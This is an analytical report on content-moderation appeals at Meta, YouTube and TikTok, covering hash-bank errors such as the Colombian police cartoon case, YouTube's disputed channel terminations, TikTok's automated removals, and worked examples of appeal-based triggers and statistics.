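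Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits and two images match if their fingerprints differ in no more than 30. A copy saved at lower quality might differ from the bank's entry in 6 bits, so it would match. A copy with a thick border might differ in 40, so it would not. Raising the threshold to 50 would match the second copy but might also match different pictures that look similar. The cartoon in Meta's bank imitated the crest of Colombia's National Police, so a loose enough threshold could have led Meta to remove images of the real crest too.

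Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning screen, or leave them alone if the bank lists harmless content. Meta can check only new uploads against the bank or also search existing posts.

When a reviewer restores a post on appeal, the bank entry that matched it stays in place, so the next person to upload the same picture loses their copy too. The platform could even remove the restored post again if it checks existing posts against the bank and hasn't exempted that one. For successful appeals to lead to corrections in the bank, the platform has to record which entry caused each removal, count the successful appeals against each entry, and have someone reconsider an entry when its count gets high.

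People who report content can face the opposite problem. If an image isn't in a bank, someone who gets one copy removed has to find and report all the others. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure, which Meta did not add to a bank until the board asked about it. Meta had added an image resembling an American public figure because of media reports, but the Indian image had received no such coverage.

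### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment. It showed three officers kicking and beating a person on the ground, with a book and a pencil nearby. The crest included the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

Meta's software removed the comment 16 months later, in January 2022, because it matched an entry in a bank for criminal organisations. The comment had three views and no user reports. A human reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

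Meta told the board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank for dangerous organisations. The decision does not explain how the cartoon got past this check. Two reviewers may have made the same mistake, as in the wampum belt case, or Meta may have added the cartoon to the bank without a second review.

The user appealed and lost. This time Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, on violence and incitement. This suggests that Meta reassessed the cartoon rather than just rerunning the matching software, but the result was still wrong. The user was presumably among the five people whose appeals failed. In the other 210 cases, 98 percent of the total, reviewers decided that the cartoon broke no rule.

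Those 210 people got the reconsideration they asked for, but people who had not appealed got none. Meta told the board how many copies the bank had removed but barred it from publishing the number. On Facebook in the EU in early 2025, there were about 9 appeals over ordinary content for every 100 removals. At that rate, the bank would have removed roughly 2,300 copies, though Colombians may have been much more or less likely to appeal over a political cartoon.

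Meta had a system linking appeals to bank entries. Around the time Meta removed the user's comment, the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers. A month later, when the board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the entry. The board could not determine whether the engineers had told the people responsible for judging the content, and Meta did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

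After the board selected the case, Meta restored the remaining copies and cancelled the strikes and restrictions that came with the removals. It could have done this much earlier, since it already had the evidence from the appeals.

### What the board asked for and how Meta replied

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess bank entries that lead to many appeals and many successful ones. It also recommended that Meta limit the time between flagging an entry for review and taking it out of the bank, and publish, for each rule, how often its banks contain content that doesn't belong there.

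Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, accepts the first two recommendations in part. Meta said most banks already had automated alerts for unusual spikes in appeals. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement after "a small number of successful appeals" if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. For some established banks, staff picked out content with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours for possible review. Reviewers can move a banked picture they find harmless to an "ignore" bank so that Meta does not remove it again.

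Meta declined to publish error rates for each rule. It argued that figures for individual banks could confuse people, because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. The cartoon case weakens that argument, since the entry stayed in the bank even though appeals corrected 210 mistakes. Error rates could still mislead, though, because one bad entry for a popular picture can do more damage than a hundred for pictures that people rarely post. Meta would therefore also need to publish how many posts the bad entries affected, as the board suggested.

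The circuit breaker is close to what the board wanted, but Meta did not define a "small number" or a reasonable ratio. The board had asked Meta to disclose the trigger to it, so the board may know more than the public does.

Meta's later documents describe the trigger in different ways. In its EU report for the first half of 2025, Meta says it re-reviews a bank entry with "abnormal signals", which can include an unusual rate of successful appeals. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes a system that detects when banked content increasingly matches harmless posts. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta says the system responds to a high volume of matches by pausing enforcement so that staff can review the entry. If they miss the target time, the system suspends enforcement permanently.

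The pause fixes an obvious fault in the cartoon case, where the entry stayed active while nobody acted on the alert. But a wrongly banked picture that few people post might never produce enough matches to trigger a review, even if every appeal succeeded. Meta may also use the rate of successful appeals, but its summary mentions only the number of matches.

Meta considers the recommendation on time limits complete. It gave the board its guidance in confidence and has not published the volume that triggers a pause or the target time for review. The board also wanted a year of data on how well Meta met its target, but Meta's update does not mention any. The automation overturn rate can't substitute for that data, because it combines all of Meta's automated systems and one bad entry in a matching bank would barely affect it.

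Sometimes a bank entry is reasonable but the context makes a particular match wrong. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* concerned three Instagram posts, two of which used the Odal rune, an old letter that the Nazis adopted as a symbol. Meta left up the one that showed drawings of the rune with an apparently neutral account of its early history, and removed the other, which showed the rune with a swastika and a white supremacist slogan. The board asked for alerts when removals of a symbol spike, and Meta replied that its system already covers symbols in these banks.

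Deleting an entry for such a symbol would let more hateful posts through, while keeping it could remove harmless ones. Meta could instead have the software send matching posts to a reviewer. Meta would need more reviewers, but it would not have to treat every use of the symbol the same way.

### A worked example of a trigger

A simple rule shows how few appeals a platform might need to spot a bad entry. Suppose that users win one in ten appeals against a sound entry, meaning one that belongs in the bank. If the appeals are independent, the chance that the first five all succeed is

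0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. A platform could suspend any entry whose first five appeals all succeed and rarely be wrong. If a million sound entries each drew at least five appeals, it would wrongly suspend about ten of them.

This rule would have suspended the cartoon's entry after five of the 215 appeals if the first five had all succeeded. The board does not say in what order the outcomes came. If the order was random, there is about an 89 percent chance that the first five succeeded.

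The platform could instead act on any five successful appeals in a row. This would have suspended the cartoon's entry by the 30th appeal, whatever the order of the outcomes. It would also cause more false alarms, because a sound entry has more chances to produce such a run. Over 215 appeals, about one sound entry in 500 would be suspended by mistake.

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption and may be too low for some policies. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook restored 41 percent of the items that users appealed under its policy on dangerous organisations, which was the basis for removing the cartoon, and 55 percent under its nudity policy. These figures include removals by classifiers and people, and some may come from bad bank entries, so they probably don't show how often appeals succeed when the bank entry is sound. The table uses them to test the rule under harsher assumptions.

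| Appeals won against a sound entry | Chance that the first five all succeed | Run needed to make that chance 1 in 100,000 or less | When that run would have stopped the cartoon's entry, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 30th appeal |
| 41% | about 1 in 90 | 13 | 78th appeal |
| 55% | about 1 in 20 | 20 | 120th appeal |

Even a rule requiring 20 successful appeals in a row would have caught the cartoon long before its last appeal. The table also supports Meta's view that different banks need different standards, since five successful appeals are strong evidence under one rule and weak evidence under another.

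Such a rule works only if the appeals get an independent review. If software rejects them by running the same match again, even the worst entry will appear sound. Human reviewers could cause a similar problem if they defer to the bank, since Meta says reviewers can get guidance from its banks on banked content.

### Linked appeals and dangerous material

The calculation assumes that, for a sound entry, the result of one appeal does not affect the chance that the next succeeds. But one reviewer might handle several appeals and make the same mistake in each, or a bug might grant every appeal for an hour. Five successes would then be much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Requiring successful appeals from different reviewers on different days would reduce the problem, though reviewers following the same bad instructions could still make the same mistake.

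Users may also coordinate their appeals. Supporters of a terrorist group could file hundreds of appeals to get a propaganda video out of the bank, but reviewers would presumably reject most of them. The supporters could instead post the video with captions condemning it. Meta allows people to condemn dangerous organisations or report on them, so a reviewer might rightly restore each copy. After enough successful appeals, the rule would suspend the entry, and the supporters could post the video without the captions.

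To prevent this, reviewers could record whether they restored a post because the picture was harmless or because of the words around it. Only appeals that succeeded because the picture was harmless would count towards suspending the entry. The platform could also give less weight to appeals from new or connected accounts, but it would risk ignoring real users appealing against the same mistake.

The number of successful appeals needed to suspend an entry should also depend on how much harm wrongly suspending it could do. As an invented example, suppose that one entry in 1,000 is wrong, and that users win 98 percent of appeals against a wrong entry and 10 percent against a correct one. After five successes in a row, the probability that the entry is wrong is 98.9 percent. If leaving up a terrorist video does 100 times as much harm as removing a harmless post, the platform should suspend the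 entry only when that probability is above 99.0 percent. Five successes would fall just short, and a sixth would be enough. A platform can therefore be much more cautious about dangerous material without waiting for hundreds of appeals.

Meta's rule for late reviews looks riskier for terrorist and child abuse material. A video of a real attack could produce a surge in matches just when moderators are busiest. If they missed the deadline, the system Meta describes would stop acting on the video. Meta's public summary does not mention an exception for banks of such material, though the confidential guidance may contain one. A safer approach for those banks would be to keep new matches hidden during the review and alert a senior staff member if the review runs late.

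When users can't appeal a removal, as with child exploitation imagery on Meta in 2022, the platform has to find bad entries in its bank in other ways. It can, for example, have two reviewers approve each entry and have experts check samples of the matches.

Before Meta launches new matching technology, it already runs the software without letting it act on content. The software records what it would have done, and people check whether it was right. Platforms could test individual bank entries the same way. For example, reviewers could look at an entry's first 20 matches before the platform starts deleting anything that matches it. The delay would be easy to justify for a political cartoon but not for child abuse material.

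### Banks shared between companies

Companies also share fingerprints through the shared database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, noted in its comment on the cartoon case that Meta takes part (CDT, 2022). It thought the cartoon was probably in an in-house bank, but could not tell whether Meta kept the GIFCT fingerprints in the same bank or managed them separately.

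Sharing fingerprints can spread a wrong entry to platforms whose staff never judged the original picture. Suppose company A adds a news photograph to its bank by mistake and shares the fingerprint with companies B and C. A user of B wins an appeal, and B deletes the entry from its bank. Unless B passes on the correction, A and C may go on removing the photograph. B could also import the entry again when it next updates from the shared database, unless it keeps a list of entries it has rejected.

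Sharing a fingerprint also splits the evidence of a mistake among companies. If each of the three companies grants two appeals, none of them reaches a trigger of five, although together they have granted six. Pooling the results would reveal the problem sooner. The companies could report only the fingerprint, the number of appeals and the number that succeeded, without exchanging users' names or posts.

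When one company grants an appeal, the others should review the entry rather than delete it automatically, and ideally they should be told the reason for the decision. That company may have different rules, or it may have restored the post because of its caption. If the company that added the entry withdraws it as a mistake, the others have a much stronger reason to stop using it.

Shared entries can also be hard to check, because a reviewer cannot see the picture from its fingerprint. A company may have to wait for a matching post on its own platform or ask the company that supplied the entry. For child abuse material, sending the image to another company for a second opinion could be illegal, so an authorised organisation might have to do the checking.

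In its reply on the cartoon, Meta describes changes to its own banks but does not say what happens to fingerprints it has shared with or received from other companies. Article 20 of the DSA does not require a platform that reverses a removal to tell other companies about the mistake.

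## YouTube: appeals against channel terminations

YouTube says people review appeals against removed videos and terminated channels. In November 2025, creators who had lost appeals within minutes publicly disputed this. The company re-examined hundreds of complaints and upheld most of the terminations, but it has not published how many channels it restores on appeal.

### What creators can appeal, and for how long

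The deadline depends on the penalty.

| What YouTube did | Time to appeal | Number of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a video, post, playlist, thumbnail or link | 1 year | 1 |
| Issued a warning or strike | 6 months | 1 |
| Terminated a channel | 1 year | 1, according to YouTube in November 2025 |
| Suspended a channel from the Partner Program | 7 days before the suspension, if YouTube gives notice, or 21 days after it | 1, but the creator can re-apply after 90 days |

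YouTube can terminate a channel after a third Community Guidelines strike. Under the deadlines in YouTube's *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*, a creator who waits eight months can still appeal the removal of a video but not the strike that came with it. Creators who delete the disputed video keep the strike and lose the right to appeal. If an appeal succeeds, YouTube restores the video and withdraws the strike, though it may restrict the video to adults. Losing an appeal brings no extra penalty.

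The Partner Program gives creators a share of advertising revenue. YouTube lets some suspended members appeal with a video of up to five minutes that shows how they film and edit, and it promises a decision within 14 days. If YouTube warns a creator of a coming suspension, an appeal within seven days puts the suspension on hold. A creator who loses that appeal cannot appeal again.

The 21-day limit is much shorter than the six months that the DSA gives users to contest restrictions on earning money. YouTube tells suspended creators in the EU that they may have additional options, which might compensate for the shorter limit.

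To appeal a termination, the creator signs in to YouTube Studio, the site for managing channels, reads the reason and types an explanation. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* mentions a limit on repeat appeals but doesn't give the number. A terminated creator stops earning, may lose unpaid revenue and can no longer download the channel's videos. The creator is also not allowed to use or create any other channel, or to appear repeatedly or prominently in someone else's.

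Creators have less opportunity to make their case when they appeal a channel termination than when they appeal a loss of advertising revenue. A termination appeal cannot include a video showing how they work, and if it fails, they have no ordinary way to return to YouTube for at least a year. For copyright terminations, the creator instead sends a counter-notification, which begins a legal process.

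### The dispute of November 2025

The dispute began in late October, when creators noticed that YouTube was flagging individual technology tutorials as dangerous or harmful after allowing them for years. They suspected that software was also deciding their appeals. YouTube denied that automation was behind the removals (Belanger, 2025, *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials*).

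By early November, people were complaining that YouTube had terminated whole channels, some for spam and others because it had linked them to banned accounts. Creators with anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of subscribers reported on X that YouTube had rejected their appeals within minutes.

On 8 November, staff running TeamYouTube, the company's support account on X, told a creator called JAm imran that "appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time to get a response", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The creator had been waiting for a decision since 1 October. Manual review could explain a wait of more than five weeks, but creators who had received decisions within minutes objected to the claim.

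TeamYouTube and the company's Trust & Safety team then reviewed hundreds of social media posts and the channels behind them, outside the normal appeals process. On 13 November, YouTube said it had upheld the "vast majority" of the terminations and overturned "only a handful of nuanced cases", according to a statement quoted by Creator Handbook, a trade site for video creators. It also said it had found no bug.

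Some of the upheld terminations were for mass-uploading low-value videos or copying other creators' work with few changes. Others were for luring viewers to other websites or adding shocking violence to the end of cartoons, PPC Land reports. These are sensible reasons to remove a channel, and creators removed for them may still complain. But YouTube was checking its own decisions, and without exact numbers nobody else can tell how large the "handful" was. It was also reviewing channels whose owners had complained in public, so the result doesn't show how often terminations are wrong.

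The dispute continued after the statement. On the day it appeared, YouTube terminated the channel of Nani Josh, an animator with 650,000 subscribers, for spam. Josh said that every video was original and that YouTube had rejected the appeal in five minutes. The technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that by the start of December, almost every recent post on YouTube's official X account carried a Community Note, a correction written by X users.

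### Enderman and SplashPlate

Enderman, who makes technology videos, had more than 350,000 subscribers when YouTube terminated the channel. The company had linked it to an unrelated Japanese channel that had broken YouTube's rules. Enderman blamed an automated system and said nobody had reviewed the case before the ban. PiunikaWeb describes the termination as a mistake.

YouTube says it uses both software and people to find channels related to a banned one. But a reviewer could not tell from Enderman's videos whether the channel was really linked to a banned one. Enderman had to prove there was no connection, which is hard without knowing what YouTube thinks the connection is.

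In SplashPlate's case, the evidence was easier to check. YouTube terminated his Pokémon channel on 9 December 2025 on the grounds that he had evaded an earlier ban. Another channel, EvolutionArmy, had copied one of his videos with his watermark still on it. According to PPC Land, YouTube's software apparently flagged SplashPlate as the one reposting banned material.

TeamYouTube told him several times that the termination would stand and called it "final". It reversed the decision the next day, after the case drew wide attention, and said the channel was not in violation. A reviewer could probably have worked out who had copied whom by comparing the watermark and the upload dates, so either nobody compared them before TeamYouTube sent the "final" messages or someone did it badly.

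### Channels restored after attention on X

Other creators got results by complaining in public. YouTube restored the film analysis channel Final Verdict after its posts on X spread widely, and restored the true crime channel The Dark Archive after its owner tagged TeamYouTube. It also admitted wrongly stopping the streamer ProkoTV from broadcasting live. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* suggests that X can serve as a parallel appeal route.

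YouTube terminated one creator's channel, which had more than 100,000 subscribers, over a comment the creator had written from a different account at age 13. YouTube later apologised and called the ban a mistake.

These cases show that YouTube makes exceptions to its limit of one appeal. In its November review, YouTube looked again at channels whose owners had complained on social media. Creators with a large audience are more likely to get such a review than someone with 200 subscribers and an equally good case. Like the Meta accounts restored after press enquiries, these cases can't show how often appeals fail.

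Public attention did not always restore a channel permanently. PPC Land reports that YouTube's support staff told some creators their channels were coming back, but that YouTube terminated them again hours later. Perhaps a second reviewer disagreed with the first, or the software that had caused the original termination flagged the channel again.

### Why rejections might arrive in minutes

One innocent explanation for the quick rejections is that some creators were appealing for the second time. YouTube doesn't review the channel again after a repeat appeal. It sends a standard email saying that it has already denied the previous one, which could easily arrive within a minute. This doesn't explain the quick rejection of Nani Josh's appeal, which appears to have been a first appeal. Creators who kept their emails could check the wording to see whether they received this standard reply.

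A quick decision might also have come from a person. In a video for creators, a YouTube product manager said that people evaluate every appeal against a Community Guidelines strike. Reviewers can work quickly because they go straight to the moment that led to the restriction instead of watching the whole video, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Answers Questions About Community Guidelines Appeals*.

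This method works for a strike over one scene, but not for a termination based on a false link, like Enderman's, which no moment in a video could confirm or refute. A spam termination usually depends on a pattern across many videos, though a reviewer who sees 500 near-identical clips may still decide quickly. A five-minute answer also means the reviewer reached the appeal almost at once, while JAm imran's had been waiting for weeks. YouTube may run a much shorter queue for some kinds of appeal.

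Automation best explains the fastest rejections. PiunikaWeb reports rejections in under a minute, which leaves hardly any time for someone to read the appeal and look at the channel. If those were first appeals, software probably made the decisions, perhaps with a person approving them in bulk. A rejection after five minutes could have come from a person or from software. The creators themselves reported all these times.

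Automated rejections would contradict what TeamYouTube told JAm imran, but not necessarily the Help Center, where YouTube promises human review when someone appeals a "content decision". Terminating a channel because of who supposedly owns it is arguably not a decision about content. Google's *Complying with the Digital Services Act* says the YouTube team "reviews all creator appeals", but in a passage about removed and restricted videos. YouTube's written commitment to human review is therefore clearer for videos than for channels.

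The EU audit offers little help. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists several audit recommendations on reporting illegal content but none on Article 20. The audit covered the year to May 2025, before the dispute.

### What creators know when they appeal

Reviewers are more likely to reject an appeal quickly when the creator has given them nothing specific to consider. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil liberties group, has complained to Ireland's media regulator that YouTube's explanations are too vague for users to contest. GFF's *Complaint against Google Ireland Limited* describes hate speech decisions in which YouTube gave the same general summary of its policy as both the facts of the case and its reasoning.

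GFF took these examples from the EU's public database of moderation decisions. YouTube might tell creators more by email than it submits to the database. But in November 2025 the company said it was working on more specific policy descriptions and timestamps because creators often asked for them. If reviewers already use timestamps to decide appeals, YouTube could presumably show creators those timestamps before they appeal.

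Enderman, accused of running a banned channel, would have needed the other channel's name and at least a general description of the evidence, such as a shared payment account. A timestamp wouldn't help someone facing that accusation. If YouTube, like Meta, wants to keep such details from people evading bans, it could still let the reviewer ask the creator specific questions before deciding.

### Twelve million terminated channels

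In December 2025, a creator pointed out that YouTube had terminated more than 12 million channels that year (Glaze, 2025, *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025*). The total probably covers only the first nine months, since Google's figures then ran to September. It also combines two counting methods. Before April 2025, YouTube could count a channel several times if it had broken several rules, but since then it has counted each terminated channel only once.

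YouTube said that most of the terminations were for spam, scams, impersonation and other deceptive or repetitive content. Creator Handbook reports that the company did not say how many it had overturned. YouTube has told creators that it reverses "a small percentage" of its enforcement actions, but an error rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 12,000 wrongly terminated channels.

A creator called Caleb C has claimed that automated systems wrongly terminated millions of channels, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Even 2 million would be one in six of the reported total. The published cases can't support an estimate close to that, especially if spammers created many of the terminated channels in bulk.

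YouTube defends automation as the only way to handle so many uploads. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Time magazine in December that its AI moderation was improving "literally every week". MoistCr1TiKaL, a prominent YouTuber, wanted software only to flag channels and a person to decide every termination.

Spending one minute on each of 12 million channels would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 110 full-time reviewers, which is less than one might expect for so many channels. A minute would often be enough to recognise obvious spam, but not to investigate a suspected link between two accounts. YouTube could reserve longer reviews for established channels and for terminations based on suspected links.

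### Appeals over videos, advertising and accounts

Since 2020, the appeals total in Google's worldwide Community Guidelines report for YouTube has counted only appeals over removed videos, not channel terminations. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. It reinstates far fewer. For July to September 2023, Google first reported 31,183 reinstated videos, then lowered the figure to 26,483 after finding bugs in its reporting system.

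If YouTube still reinstated that many videos a quarter, it would reverse about 0.3 percent of removals. As with Facebook's terminated accounts, this percentage would not be an error rate.

The EU figures are more detailed. The table uses data for January to June 2025 from Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). The last column leaves out appeals that ended without a decision.

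| Subject of the appeal | Appeals received | Decisions upheld | Decisions reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, apart from advertising | 489,532 | 193,764 | 247,357 | 56% |
| Advertising on YouTube | 1,716,472 | 1,093,121 | 619,437 | 36% |
| Google accounts and some advertising notices, across all services | 568,273 | 525,731 | 40,727 | 7% |

Google says that most of the reversals in the first row lifted limits on how much a video could earn, so the 56 percent is not the success rate for terminated channels. The remaining reversals, fewer than 124,000, cover removed videos, strikes, terminations and everything else. Google says it expects many earnings limits to be reversed, and it encourages creators to appeal when they think its systems have made a mistake.

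Even with a high reversal rate, creators lose money while they wait for appeals over payments, and a video may attract most of its viewers in its first few days. Since March 2025, YouTube has sometimes added a check, possibly by a person, before deciding whether a video is suitable for advertising. This may delay the decision by up to 24 hours but should prevent some of the mistakes that now lead to appeals.

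The last row includes people who lost their entire Google account, and with it access to YouTube. Google changed only 7 percent of the decisions in this row. Perhaps Google is more careful before it closes an account, or many of the appeals come from spammers. Its reviewers may be less willing to reverse such a serious penalty. Google does not separate the account appeals from the advertising notices, so the 7 percent is only a rough guide.

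Nearly all of the appeals in the first row came from people whose content or accounts YouTube had restricted. Only 5,782 came from people who had reported something that YouTube left up. In 2022, Meyer and Pershan found no way to make this kind of appeal on YouTube, so the DSA seems to have created a right that few YouTube users exercise.

Google reports that the median appeal was decided in less than a day in all three rows, a figure too imprecise to settle the argument about instant rejections.

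### The 1.5 million suspensions

Maynard counts 1.5 million YouTube suspensions for unfounded appeals in the second half of 2025. Google's report for the previous six months suggests that this figure does not mean 1.5 million people were barred from appealing.

In that report, Google says that YouTube does not restrict users' ability to submit complaints, so it lists no suspended users for YouTube. It separately lists 114,362 appeals about advertising on YouTube that it suspended or did not process because it considered them unfounded. This figure counts appeals, so a single advertiser could have filed hundreds of them.

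Maynard's YouTube totals include advertising, so his figure of 1.5 million is probably the same count of advertising appeals six months later, unless YouTube began suspending ordinary users in the meantime. Even then, the count would have grown thirteenfold. This may be because Google changed what it counts when it moved to the EU's common reporting template between the two reports, or because a few advertisers filed a very large number of appeals.

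This also affects the share of appeals that YouTube granted in that half-year, which was 9.6 percent. If each suspension was one appeal, the suspensions account for at most 1.5 million of the 7 million appeals. Excluding them would raise the rate only to about 12 percent, so unfounded appeals of this kind explain little of the low rate.

In the first half of 2025, Google reversed 40 percent of the decisions it reconsidered on YouTube and its advertising combined, or about 867,000. In the second half, the number of appeals more than tripled, while the number of reversals fell to roughly 670,000. Stricter reviewers could explain part of the fall in the reversal rate, but most of it came from millions of additional appeals that failed. Advertisers filed 78 percent of the appeals in the first half. If they also filed most of the additional ones, the lower rate is weak evidence of how creators'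 appeals fared.

### Starting again after a year

On 8 October 2025, shortly before the dispute, YouTube began a pilot that lets some creators whose channels it terminated request a new one. They can apply one year after the termination, when their right to appeal expires. Creators whose channels were terminated for copyright infringement or for breaking the Creator Responsibility rules are not eligible. Accepted creators start with no subscribers and none of their old videos, but they can later apply to rejoin the Partner Program.

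The pilot makes sense for creators who broke the rules and have since changed, but it is a poor substitute for a successful appeal if the creator did nothing wrong. YouTube does not have to admit a mistake, and the creator loses a year's income and an audience that may have taken a decade to build. The pilot also doesn't help creators who need their old videos, because YouTube does not let them download their content after a termination.

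### Rulings from outside bodies

Creators in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies received 78 eligible disputes about YouTube. They ruled against YouTube in all 12 cases they decided on the merits, and Google implemented none of the rulings. The median case took 151 days.

Twelve cases are too few to show how often YouTube's own appeals reach the wrong result. The certified bodies may also have had to decide some of them without seeing the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received no content from YouTube and so could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

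The creator of Chase Car, an electric car news channel, described one such dispute on Reddit. Software had stopped the channel from earning money, and a human reviewer then cleared it. Months later, YouTube terminated the channel for spam. An EU dispute body found that the termination "was not rightful", but YouTube had not acted on the ruling when the creator last posted about it.

The creator's account is the only public version of events. YouTube could have had new evidence, since months had passed and a channel that qualifies for advertising can later break the spam rules. But if YouTube terminated the channel for videos that the reviewer had cleared, it repeated a mistake that one of its staff had corrected.

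## TikTok: appeals against automated removals

Software made 97.4 percent of TikTok's video removals worldwide between April and June 2026, the highest share so far, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya* (2026). TikTok has said that moderators decide appeals against removals, but there is little independent evidence for this. In the EU, users reportedly won about 46 percent of their appeals in the second half of 2025, while TikTok claims that its moderation is about 99 percent accurate. The way TikTok calculates accuracy explains most of this apparent conflict.

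### From upload to appeal

TikTok's software checks a video before anyone except the uploader can see it. It analyses the images, sound and text, and compares them with material that TikTok has already judged. If the software finds a possible violation, it removes the video or passes it to a moderator; otherwise, TikTok publishes the video. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, software acts alone only when there is "a high degree of confidence" that the video breaks the rules. Moderators may also check published videos that users report or that attract many views.

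Until July 2021, a member of TikTok's safety team had to confirm violations found at upload in the United States and Canada. That month, TikTok (2021) announced that software would begin removing some videos by itself. In the EU, software made only about half of the removals at the end of 2023. The table uses TikTok's figures for October to December 2023.

| What TikTok removed or banned | Number | Share handled automatically |
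|---|---|---|
| Videos and livestreams, all rules | 12.8 million | 49% |
| – Sensitive and mature themes | 5.1 million | 53% |
| – Regulated goods and commercial activities | 3.6 million | 59% |
| – Mental and behavioural health | 2.5 million | 68% |
| – Safety and civility | 2.2 million | 38% |
| – Youth safety and well-being | 1.9 million | 0.6% |
| Advertisements | 0.1 million | 33% |
| Accounts | 3.2 million | 19% |

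A video can break several rules, so the rows for individual rules overlap.

Moderators made nearly all the youth safety removals in 2023, so people who appealed one were almost always asking TikTok to overrule a moderator. In the California filing, however, TikTok gives youth safety as an example of the clear-cut violations that software removes without human involvement. The filing is about the American service, but Europe has probably changed too. Software made 94.1 percent of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today (2026), although that total includes comments, which the 2023 figures left out. Today, a person may not see a removed post until the appeal, or may never see it.

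TikTok tells users why it removed a post and how to appeal. Users can also appeal when TikTok keeps a video out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, but they first have to turn on analytics in their settings. In many cases they can add a written explanation. GFF says that TikTok, like YouTube, gives users too little explanation to contest a decision, and that users who ask TikTok for details frequently get none or wait a long time. TikTok's American terms of service also prohibit "unfounded" appeals, which might put off people who are unsure of their case.

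### Who decides the appeals

In the California filing, TikTok says that appeals "will be sent to content moderators", who decide whether to restore the post or account. In both of its EU reports for 2023, it said only that appeals "may be sent to moderators", which would allow software to decide some of them. The weaker wording in the EU reports is surprising, because the DSA restricts automated decisions on appeals. TikTok may have changed its practice since 2023, or only its wording. The filing may also cover only appeals in the United States, because it comes from a joint venture that took over the American service in January 2026.

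TikTok's press service gave another description in 2026, saying that specialists review "more complex and disputed cases", including posts that users have reported, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan* (2026). "Disputed cases" could include every appeal, or the phrase could mean that people review only the hard ones.

TikTok was among the platforms in KPMG's audit comparison, and none of them failed on human involvement in appeals. However, passing an audit doesn't prove that anyone read the appeals.

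A failed appeal by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is also hard to interpret. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes a video in which one of the charity's fact-checkers explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour" and said automated systems had identified the violation. The appeal may have failed because software repeated the mistake, or because a moderator looked too quickly to notice that the video was giving advice.

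In the second half of 2024, outside dispute bodies ruled against TikTok in 17 cases and for it in 13, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025). Another 29 cases ended without a formal decision. Thirty rulings are too few to show how often TikTok's own appeals reach the wrong decision.

TikTok's waiting times are no more conclusive than Meta's. At the end of 2023, the median author appeal in the EU took under 5 hours and the median reporter appeal under 2 hours, compared with under 15 hours for reports of illegal content. TikTok received 221,090 reporter appeals and took down content after 12,976 of them, about 6 percent.

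The success rate is better evidence of a real second check. As with Facebook's nudity removals, a rate near 50 percent suggests that many appeals get a different check from the original one, though not necessarily by a human. TikTok says in the filing that it is starting to use large language models in moderation and that they can be more precise than people. That belief would give it a reason to use them on appeals too, though it does not say that it does.

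### Removals and restorations worldwide

The table combines TikTok's global figures from ITWeb, ARY News' *TikTok Releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026) and allAfrica.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Videos restored | Restored, as share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 87.0% | 8.4 million | 4.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 96.7% | 8.8 million | 4.8% |
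| April–June 2026 | 188.3 million | 97.4% | 6.3 million | 3.3% |

The number of videos that TikTok removed without automation fell from about 23 million to 6 million in one quarter. Either software took over most of the removals that moderators had been making, or TikTok changed what it counts as automated.

By the second quarter of 2026, the number of videos removed by moderators had fallen to 5 million, fewer than the 6.3 million that TikTok restored. Even if TikTok restored all 5 million, software must have removed the other 1.3 million, though a few of the restored videos may have been removed in earlier quarters.

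TikTok (2026) has cited the restoration figure for late 2025, "fewer than 5%", as evidence of its accuracy. As with Facebook's terminated accounts, this counts every removal as correct unless someone successfully appealed it. Without the number of appeals, we can't tell what caused the later fall to 3.3 percent.

Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*, reports that TikTok US, the American joint venture, removed more than 14 million fake accounts. If this company now reports separately, TikTok's global totals for 2026 may not cover American videos as they did before, which would affect comparisons over time.

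### What TikTok means by accuracy

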